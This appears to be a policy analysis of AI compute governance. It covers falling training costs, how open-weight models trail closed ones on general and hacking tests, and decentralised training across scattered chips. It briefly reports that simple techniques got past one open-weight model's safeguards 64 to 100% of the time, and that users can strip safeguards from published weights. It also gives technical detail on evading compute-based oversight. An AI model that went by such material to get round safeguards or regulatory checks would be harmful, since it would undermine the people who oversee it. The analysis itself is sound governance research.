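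*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, examines how the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training the model in 2019. Seven years later, a public program called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The essay attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6 times), better data (8 times), better learning algorithms (5 times) and engineering specific to the set-up (2.5 times). The split is a rough guess by a writer who says he is no expert, but excluding hardware leaves a saving of about 100-fold, or 1.9 times a year.

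These small-scale comparisons find that training requirements fall by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, while tracking released models often gives a factor of 10 or more. Part of the gap may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on answers or other outputs from a stronger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Researchers normally count only the smaller model's compute, so the saving looks like pure progress even though training the teacher also took compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data, including text written by other models, accounts for most of the gains. Ho finds this persuasive but incomplete, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

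Distillation mainly helps developers who are behind catch up, because it cannot give a model an ability that no existing model has. An enforced worldwide limit on the largest training runs would therefore also restrict later distillation, since there would be no stronger models to distill from. A law that only requires large developers to report their runs would not have this effect.

### What becomes of a 10^26 FLOP run

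An H100 running at 40% of its full speed of about 10^15 operations a second performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Real runs reach 40 to 70% of full speed, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), so 40% is a cautious assumption. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 69 million H100-hours. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 H100s. At $3 per chip-hour, the price implied by the nanochat example, the run costs about $210 million.

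After three years of efficiency gains, the same ability would take:

| Yearly gain | FLOP | H100-hours | H100s for 90 days | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.25 × 10^25 | 8.7 million | 4,000 | $26 million |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.6 million | 1,200 | $7.7 million |
| 10× | 10^23 | 69,000 | 32 | $210,000 |
| 50× | 8 × 10^20 | 560 | fewer than 1 | $1,700 |

If training requirements fall by a factor of 3 each year, the run still needs a cluster large enough for a cloud provider to notice, but at a factor of 10 it fits in four ordinary eight-chip servers. The 50-times row is at the edge of Ho's interval, and few people would expect that rate to last three years.

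A repeat of the run drops below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP with the first improvement in efficiency. It drops below the European threshold of 10^25 after 2.1 years if training requirements fall threefold a year, or after one year if they fall tenfold. After three years at the slower rate, a developer that stays just under 10^26 could build a model that would take 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. At the faster rate, that figure is 10^29. The leading developers will still be above the threshold, since the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore continues to cover the leading developers but not those who reach the same ability later.

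### What a training threshold misses

The table assumes that a model's training compute is a fair guide to its ability, and three common techniques weaken that link.

Distillation can reduce the training compute counted for a new model, if the teacher's compute does not count towards the total. Fine-tuning can also improve a model with little additional compute. Ho's review cites estimates that individual post-training techniques can improve a model by as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Someone who starts from an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, could use a technique equivalent to a tenfold increase to match a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold counts later fine-tuning, but a technique that uses little compute adds little to the total, however much it improves the model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments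 and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved its models for 18 months through post-training alone.

The remaining technique is longer inference, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Early reasoning models, which work this way, did about as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the length of the reasoning, so each equal gain in score multiplies the compute needed per answer. Longer inference therefore suits someone who needs a few very good answers better than someone serving millions of users.

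Developers can combine these techniques, although experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the combined gain would be smaller than the product of the separate gains. Ansari also notes that regulators who rely on developers' own compute figures cannot check whether a developer used distillation, fine-tuning or a split training run to stay under a threshold.

### Would compute caps have slowed the innovations?

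A cap on compute might remain effective despite efficiency gains if it also slowed the research that produces them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

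Many of the 36 innovations took very little compute to develop. The original transformer experiments used 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the innovations needed almost no total compute because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, although some of these required many chips to test. Barnett estimates that a cap at GPT-2's training compute would have blocked only about half of the 36, as would a cap at eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone probably would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

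The totals leave out failed experiments and the later large-scale tests that persuaded developers to adopt an innovation. They are also rising, and if past trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP (excluding innovations that use almost none) and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. But researchers under a cap would find ways to use less compute, which the totals don't reflect.

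Scale dependence is a more serious problem for the method, which counts innovations without measuring their benefits. Either cap would have allowed the transformer, but most of its value appeared only when developers trained much larger models, which a cap on training runs would have prevented. Researchers might also have failed to notice that value under a cap, since an innovation that matters greatly at 10^24 FLOP can look minor at 10^17. Whitfill and colleagues take this reasoning further with a model in which algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments, so halving compute growth also halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency. They assume this link and offer limited evidence for it.

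*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that most past gains depended on scale, but suggests this may be because developers were scaling up and so found algorithms that work best at large scale. Under a compute cap, the same developers would look for methods that work within it. No past experiment can settle this, because leading developers have never had to work for long under a fixed compute limit.

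Whether efficiency gains depend on scale affects how intrusive an international agreement would have to be. One draft agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research, partly on the expectation that training requirements will fall threefold a year. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, the limit would stay effective for longer and the agreement would have less need to police research. It also argues that, in that case, holding algorithms back would be harder under plans that let training runs grow, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to find.

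### Lowering thresholds or replacing them

Barnett wants compute limits to come down because a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous if it takes 10^25 FLOP to train instead of 10^26. To keep catching the same ability for three years, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 if training requirements fall by a factor of 3 each year, and to 10^23 if they fall by a factor of 10. The slower rate would add companies that can afford a training run of several million dollars to those that regulators oversee, while the faster rate would extend oversight to anyone with $210,000, including many university groups, most of whom would be doing nothing dangerous.

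Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. That makes sense if the purpose is to single out the leading developers, since more ordinary models will pass 10^25 as budgets grow. The AI Act allows the threshold to change but gives no formula for doing so. A single threshold cannot for long both single out the leaders and catch models with a given ability, because the compute the leaders use is rising while the compute needed for any given ability is falling.

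Replacing the compute threshold would mean regulating models by what they can do. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models before release without using such a threshold, so efficiency gains do not make its approach obsolete. But developers take part voluntarily, and nobody has worked out how to verify compliance if one refuses. Testing also requires a finished model and a developer the regulator knows about.

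Training compute is still a good way to decide which new models to test first. Once tests find a dangerous ability, lowering the compute threshold can help for a while. How long depends on how fast the compute needed for that ability falls, which nobody knows to within a factor of five. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, regulators could keep up for several years by lowering the threshold annually. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, they would soon be looking for training runs on a few dozen chips, and would have to rely on controlling the models themselves.

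## Measurements of how soon leading abilities reach downloadable models and home computers

Most people who want a model with a particular ability do not need to train one. They can wait until a developer publishes the weights of a model that has it, or somewhat longer for one that runs on a home computer. This wait determines how long governments can control an ability through the few companies that have it.

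### Counting the days

Researchers usually start from an open-weight model and look back for the first closed model that scored as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index of test scores from Artificial Analysis. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had beaten that score by 3 December, so the delay had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date.

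The delay grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes this as a gap that resets with every release cycle. A delay measured on release day is therefore the shortest of the cycle. If an open-weight model is 64 days behind when it comes out and stays the best for four months, the average delay over those months is 124 days (the initial 64 plus 60, half of the four months).

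Epoch AI calculated a delay for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model that day on its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months.

That test is lenient, because Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results and counts an open-weight model as level if it wins at least 5% of the comparisons. If the model must have the higher score outright, the average delay rises to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Both scores have margins of error of several points, so the two models can count as level under the lenient test even though Kimi K2.6 scored lower.

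Mozilla estimates that downloadable models trail closed models by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as downloadable models can.

Several groups measure hacking ability separately. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on longer exercises in which a model must work through a simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost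 seven months older. AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model for *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Later that year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* scored the model's successor, GLM-5.3, on an Epoch AI index of hacking ability. In December, AISI ran further tests on three new and better defended networks for *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

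| Measurement | Open-weight models | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best on each day, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Best on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the strict test) |
| CAISI, general abilities | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |
| AISI, hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
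| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3, as of October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | About 5 months |

The delay has not shrunk steadily. Dborin's *Prediction*, which also looked back from open-weight to closed models, forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

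### Why the estimates differ

Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind the leading models on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Public tests can understate the gap because a developer can tune a model to them, or their questions can accidentally end up in the training text.

CAISI's results show a similar contrast. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, a test CAISI does not publish in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because all five models CAISI compared scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room for a gap.

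Some of the gap on private tests may also come from how testers run the models. To keep their questions secret, some testers use an outside hosting firm instead of the developer's own service, and a faulty set-up at the host can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce scores Z.ai had published. GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were also 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

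The delay also varies with the ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, lists a delay of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. All these comparisons use closed models that the public can use or that outsiders have tested. Developers sometimes keep a stronger model to themselves, and the delay behind the best existing model is then longer than these comparisons show.

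Measuring the delay backward from an open-weight model can hide how long a particular ability stayed closed. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, only 71 days behind closed models. But on an average of four benchmarks from that period, SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models did not catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until that same release, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than a year old. Both findings can be true because Llama 3.1 overtook several older closed models at once. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability needs to know how long that ability will stay closed, which a short delay at the latest release does not show.

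### Fitting a model into a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the leading closed models with the best open-weight models that fit on a single top gaming graphics card. The small models were behind by 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the delay in everyday use may be longer.

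A 2026 comparison gives a similar result. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion weights, came out in February and scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier.

The main limit on running a model at home is memory. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read weights from memory for every token, so the model runs fastest when all of them fit in the card's own memory. The card also needs room for a cache of intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text, and for the software that runs the model:

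memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + cache + software

Models often come with 16 bits, or 2 bytes, for each weight. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a step known as quantisation, reduces this to about 0.54 bytes, usually with a modest loss of quality. For a text of 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI allows about 7.1 gigabytes (GB) for the cache and 2.1 GB for the software. Qwen 3.5 Flash then needs

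35 × 0.54 + 7.1 + 2.1 = 28.1 GB.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500 in August 2025, has 32 GB of memory. The weights alone of a model with 35 billion parameters would take 70 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

By the same calculation, Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights, takes up 603 GB, or the memory of 19 such cards. GLM-5.3 is much smaller, with 320 billion weights according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

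| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Total at 4 bits | Hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 70 GB | 19 GB | 28 GB | One RTX 5090 |
| GLM-5.3 | 640 GB | 173 GB | 182 GB | Three H100s |
| Amazon Ergo | 2,200 GB | 594 GB | 603 GB | Eight H100s |

The best open-weight models therefore still need a server, though an ordinary eight-chip server is enough for Ergo. GLM-5.3 is a borderline case, because an enthusiast could fit it on six or seven gaming cards.

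Long reasoning takes more memory. Epoch AI notes that recent reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would increase the cache to about 16 GB. Qwen 3.5 Flash would then need 37 GB and no longer fit on the card, unless the user shrank the cache with one of several techniques.

Many open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. Qwen 3.5 Flash, for example, uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token, so it needs less than a tenth of the operations of an ordinary model of the same size. It still needs as much memory, because successive tokens use different weights.

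The design does make it easier to keep some of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and slower. Ergo uses 55 billion weights per token, or about 30 GB at 4 bits. If ordinary memory delivers 100 GB a second, each token takes 0.3 seconds and a 1,000-token answer takes five minutes. That might be acceptable for a single question, but it is far too slow for an agent producing millions of tokens. The computer would also need about 600 GB of memory, far more than most home computers have.

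### A period in which to prepare

The high cost of training gives governments warning time, but published weights shorten it. Once a closed model shows a dangerous ability, a downloadable model will probably have it within about three to ten months, depending on the test. AISI describes this period as time for defenders to prepare, because users can remove the safeguards from published weights.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months after the announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues found had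 strong abilities of the same kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI and AISI had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did little to prevent hacking.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners early access. Two weeks adds little to the five months, and other developers need not do the same.

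Flaws found during the warning period can still be exploited until users install the repairs. Epoch AI showed this with security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It gave the fixes to GLM-5.3, which turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

Hardware suppliers keep some influence for a while after a model is published. Someone who wants to run GLM-5.3 at full speed must buy or rent a few data-centre chips, so a seller or cloud provider could in principle ask who the customer is. But renting three H100s at $3 per chip-hour costs only $9 an hour, and thousands of harmless customers place orders of that size. Once a model with the same ability fits on a gaming card, the user no longer needs a cloud provider or a seller of data-centre chips. Epoch AI's figures suggest that this happens 6 to 12 months after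 the ability first appears in a closed model, although they describe general test scores and might not hold for hacking.

Governments can use the warning only if someone tests closed models early. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House review covers certain closed models but reportedly not open-weight ones. The omission matters less if officials treat each closed model's results as a forecast of what the public will be able to download within a year.

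### Test scores and actual harm

A delay in test scores does not show when criminals will start to use an ability or how much damage they will do. AISI runs its hacking tests on networks with no human defenders, and it warns against applying the results to other dangers. In biology, CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

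Events since the release of GLM-5.3 are hard to interpret. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing, about a month after the release, that little had visibly changed. A surge of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed in October. Lambert largely stands by his view, though nervously, and points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To exploit the Firefox flaws, for instance, an attacker would also have to lure people to a malicious website.

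The disclosures are ambiguous evidence because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) found good evidence in September that attackers used AI to write phishing messages and copy websites, but no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws. Sanabria suggests that criminals still make enough money from flaws that are years old. If that is right, the harm could come well after the ability does, and a few months without more such attacks would be weak evidence that a release was safe.

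## Experiments in training on scattered, older and consumer hardware

Downloadable models depend on developers with large clusters choosing to publish them. Several start-ups want to end that dependence by training models on chips in many places, connected over the ordinary internet. If this worked at the largest scale, regulators could no longer find major training runs by looking for enormous data centres.

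*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two cases that policy writers often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across several sites. In decentralised training, many independent participants contribute machines, with no central coordinator. Both rely on the same techniques, but a regulator can find one company with ten data centres far more easily than a thousand volunteers.

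### Why training normally takes one cluster

In the usual training method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and uses its share of a batch of text to calculate how every weight should change. The groups then average their results and apply the same change to every copy before starting the next batch. One slow or broken chip holds up all the others, and the links between chips must be very fast. Inside a cluster, they carry up to 800 gigabits a second, according to Prime Intellect, a start-up that trains models over the internet.

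Home connections typically upload about 60 megabits a second, less than a ten-thousandth of that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and needed about 235,000 updates. If each participant sends and receives a 32-bit number for every weight, one update takes

2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits a second) ≈ 8 days,

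and the whole run takes about 5,000 years.

### Fewer and smaller updates

One remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each group trains its own copy for many steps and then sends only the total change. The groups average these totals and apply the result as one large step. Its inventors found that groups could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality, which would cut the 5,000 years to ten.

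The updates can also be much smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so the saving was

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times.

Each participant kept a record of what it had not sent and added most of it to the next update, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent. The groups exchanged updates only every 30 steps, which brought the total reduction in data to about 4,400-fold. That would cut the 5,000 years to roughly 14 months, not counting the time to download everyone else's updates.

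These savings reduce quality somewhat, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had about the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Extending that trend suggests that a run with 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a centralised one, though nobody has tried it.

DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold the whole model. The alternative is to give each machine a few layers and pass intermediate results from one machine to the next. This lets small machines take part but creates traffic at every step. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, by Snewin, gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion weights split over 32 machines. Without compression, one pass through the model takes about three minutes at 100 megabits a second, compared with 0.18 seconds over a data centre's links. The start-up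 Pluralis redesigned the model so that the intermediate results were 100 times smaller.

### What people have trained

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 112 H100s in 14 groups. The groups computed for about 38 minutes, then exchanged updates for about eight minutes.

In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 by starting from an existing open-weight model, QwQ-32B, and improving it by trial and error on tasks. Most of the work in this kind of training is generating answers, which machines can do separately, even with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. More than 800 machines took part. Kryś and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 seems to perform worse than QwQ-32B in independent tests. The cause may be the training recipe rather than the scattered hardware. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

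The organisation Covenant AI completed the model Covenant-72B in March 2026. Anyone could join the training without approval, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain. Software tested samples of their updates to see whether they improved the model, and chose up to 20 participants for each round. The average round used 16.9 participants, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. Each compressed update was about 2 gigabytes, which would take over two minutes to send at the upload limit of 110 megabits a second that Lidin and colleagues give, so the participants' real connections may have been faster.

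Anyone could in principle join the training of Covenant-72B, but each participant needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100. A set of eight rents for about $50 an hour. The model was trained on some 160 of these data-centre chips. Pluralis came closer to a volunteer network, training a 7.5-billion-weight model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards. Machines dropped out so often that some could average their updates with only a tenth of the others in their group.

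Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a larger model, with 100 billion weights, that the company Macrocosmos trained in mid-2026 on 48 A100s (the data-centre chips that preceded the H100) spread over five American data centres. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so the run tested the system but didn't produce a useful model. At 9,000 tokens a second, it would have taken almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on.

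| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |
| Marin, centralised, 2026 | 535 billion (23 billion used per token) | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row, Marin's training run, is for scale. Marin is a public research project, and a foundation donated the chips for the run, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The project planned to use five times as much compute as Covenant-72B used.

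Model size alone is a poor guide to progress. 0G, a blockchain company, promotes a 2025 test with 107 billion weights, but describes it as a demonstration of a training framework and contrasts it with Covenant's downloadable model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) reported that the network behind Covenant-72B was planning a model more than ten times as large.

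### How good the models are

INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model from the previous year, scored 41.7% in the same comparison. On Epoch AI's general index, INTELLECT-1 scored about the same as a 1.5-billion-weight Alibaba model that was trained centrally with similar compute at around the same time.

Covenant-72B did much better, scoring 67.1% on MMLU. Lidin and colleagues compared it with two centrally trained models of similar size, Llama 2 70B (65.6%) and K2 from the LLM360 project (65.5%). It scored lower than both on some other tests, such as choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. After fine-tuning for conversation, it solved 64% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79% for K2.

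These results show that scattered chips can produce a working model of this size. They don't isolate the effect of scattering on performance, because the models were trained on different text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a run in 2026 should benefit from better data. Covenant-72B is weak compared with models of its own date. In the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) described it as a standard model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

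*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a closer comparison, in which Google DeepMind trained versions of its Gemma 4 models with and without a newer form of DiLoCo. On the same tests, the models averaged 64.1% with it and 64.4% without it. The loss of quality can be very small, at least with well-run data centres and a modest number of groups.

### Fast growth and a thousandfold gap

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute in leading developers' largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Yet in late 2025 the biggest decentralised runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years, after the end of this decade.

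They would also need far more machines. To estimate how many people might contribute, Epoch AI looked at earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak and performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, 100 days of computing would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, comparable to GPT-4's training and twice the European threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training are very different work, so the figure is only a rough order of magnitude.

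The other comparison is Bitcoin, whose participants earn money. Epoch AI values the network's equipment at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could carry out a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these two cases it infers that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their fast growth could last three to six years. But at 20-fold growth a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, so decentralised training would reach the limit suggested by these comparisons before it caught up.

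Growth may already have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out about 16 months later. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than the growth at leading developers. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, but they don't show the gap closing.

A regulator concerned with one dangerous ability has less time than this gap suggests, because the compute needed to train a model with that ability keeps falling. Suppose it takes 10^26 FLOP today, about 200 times what Covenant-72B used. If decentralised runs grow fivefold a year and the compute needed falls threefold a year, a decentralised run could produce such a model in about two years, ignoring any loss of quality. Based on recent experience, people could probably have downloaded a model with that ability long before then. Decentralised training therefore matters most if the companies that now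 publish weights stop doing so, a possibility that Kryś and colleagues raise.

### Companies that join their own data centres

Large companies have a stronger reason to spread out training because few places can supply enough electricity for the next generation of clusters. They can also connect their sites with private optical fibre. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights on about 3,000 chips in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed of a single site.

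Google's newer method needs much less bandwidth. Google used it to train a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Groups of chips did not have to wait for each other, which also limits the damage when hardware fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. Conventional training did useful work only 40% of the time, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86%.

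Miller (2026), in *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute*, expects such methods to supplement the largest clusters rather than replace them. Inspectors would still have big, visible sites to watch, but they could no longer assume that a modest site meant a modest training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that even a 30% increase in cost would not deter a state that had decided to break an agreement.

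### Old data-centre chips and gaming cards

Google also mixed two generations of its own chips in one run without losing quality. Pluralis mixed consumer cards by sending more work to the faster ones. In its example, an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, was about five times as fast as a T4, an older data-centre chip. Older chips can therefore be useful without slowing the whole run, which gives owners a reason to keep using them.

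The penalty for using older or consumer chips is mostly in electricity and memory. The table uses Nvidia's specifications for a 16-bit number format common in training. The last column shows how many chips, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, would match the total operations of the Covenant-72B run. Cards on home connections would probably not reach that speed.

| Chip | Memory | Operations a second | Power | Energy per operation (H100 = 1) | Chips needed |
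|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 9.9 × 10^14 | 700 W | 1 | 160 |
| A100 | 80 GB | 3.1 × 10^14 | 400 W | 1.8 | 500 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 2.1 × 10^14 | 575 W | 3.9 | 740 |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 0.7 × 10^14 | 350 W | 7 | 2,200 |

The extra electricity for a run of this size is affordable. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, power for the chips would cost about $24,000 with H100s and $160,000 with RTX 3090s. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be very difficult on these old gaming cards, because it would take about 450,000 of them and 160 megawatts of power.

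Memory limits gaming cards more than speed does. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chip must store proposed changes and running averages as well as the weights. An RTX 5090 can run a compressed model with 35 billion weights, but on its own it can train a model with only about 2 billion. Training a larger model requires splitting it among many cards, which brings back the heavy traffic between machines.

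Old data-centre chips avoid much of this problem, since an A100 can have as much memory as an H100. But a newer B200 is cheaper for the same amount of training, because it performs about seven times as many operations a second as an A100 for five times the price. Cruz rented A100s for $1.25 an hour each and presents this as a large saving over B200s, at about $6.25. Old chips are attractive mainly to people who already own them, can get them very cheaply or cannot buy new ones.

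A former Bitcoin mine provides a building and a large power connection, but its owner still has to get AI chips because Bitcoin mining chips can do nothing but mine. The price and efficiency figures that Epoch AI uses imply that the Bitcoin network draws about 14 gigawatts and has about $30 billion of equipment. Only about $11 billion of that is sites and electrical infrastructure, and the rest is mining machines. Controls on chip sales therefore still affect converted cryptocurrency mines, unless the miners used graphics cards, as many did for other currencies.

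### The limits of controls on new sales

Licensing rules for sellers apply when a new chip leaves the manufacturer or its distributors, so they do not cover chips already in use. Epoch AI estimated that the world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of that total. Export law can still forbid an owner from sending a controlled chip abroad, but the manufacturer usually takes no part in a second-hand sale and may never learn of it. Most gaming cards fall below the performance threshold for export controls, and shops sell them to millions of people who only want to play games.

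The supply of used chips also grows as companies replace their equipment. Google's method could slow this growth by giving companies a reason to keep older chips running.

In Ansari's account, Mueller, the strongest sceptic, argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling all such computing, which is unrealistic at best. This argument fits small runs better than large ones. Every decentralised run so far has used less than a twentieth of the compute set by the European threshold, and better communication methods do not reduce the number of operations a model needs. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful for the foreseeable future. They suggest extending them to the networking equipment inside servers and to the speed of chip memory, which participants need even when the connections between sites are slow.

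## Court cases and estimates of chip smuggling

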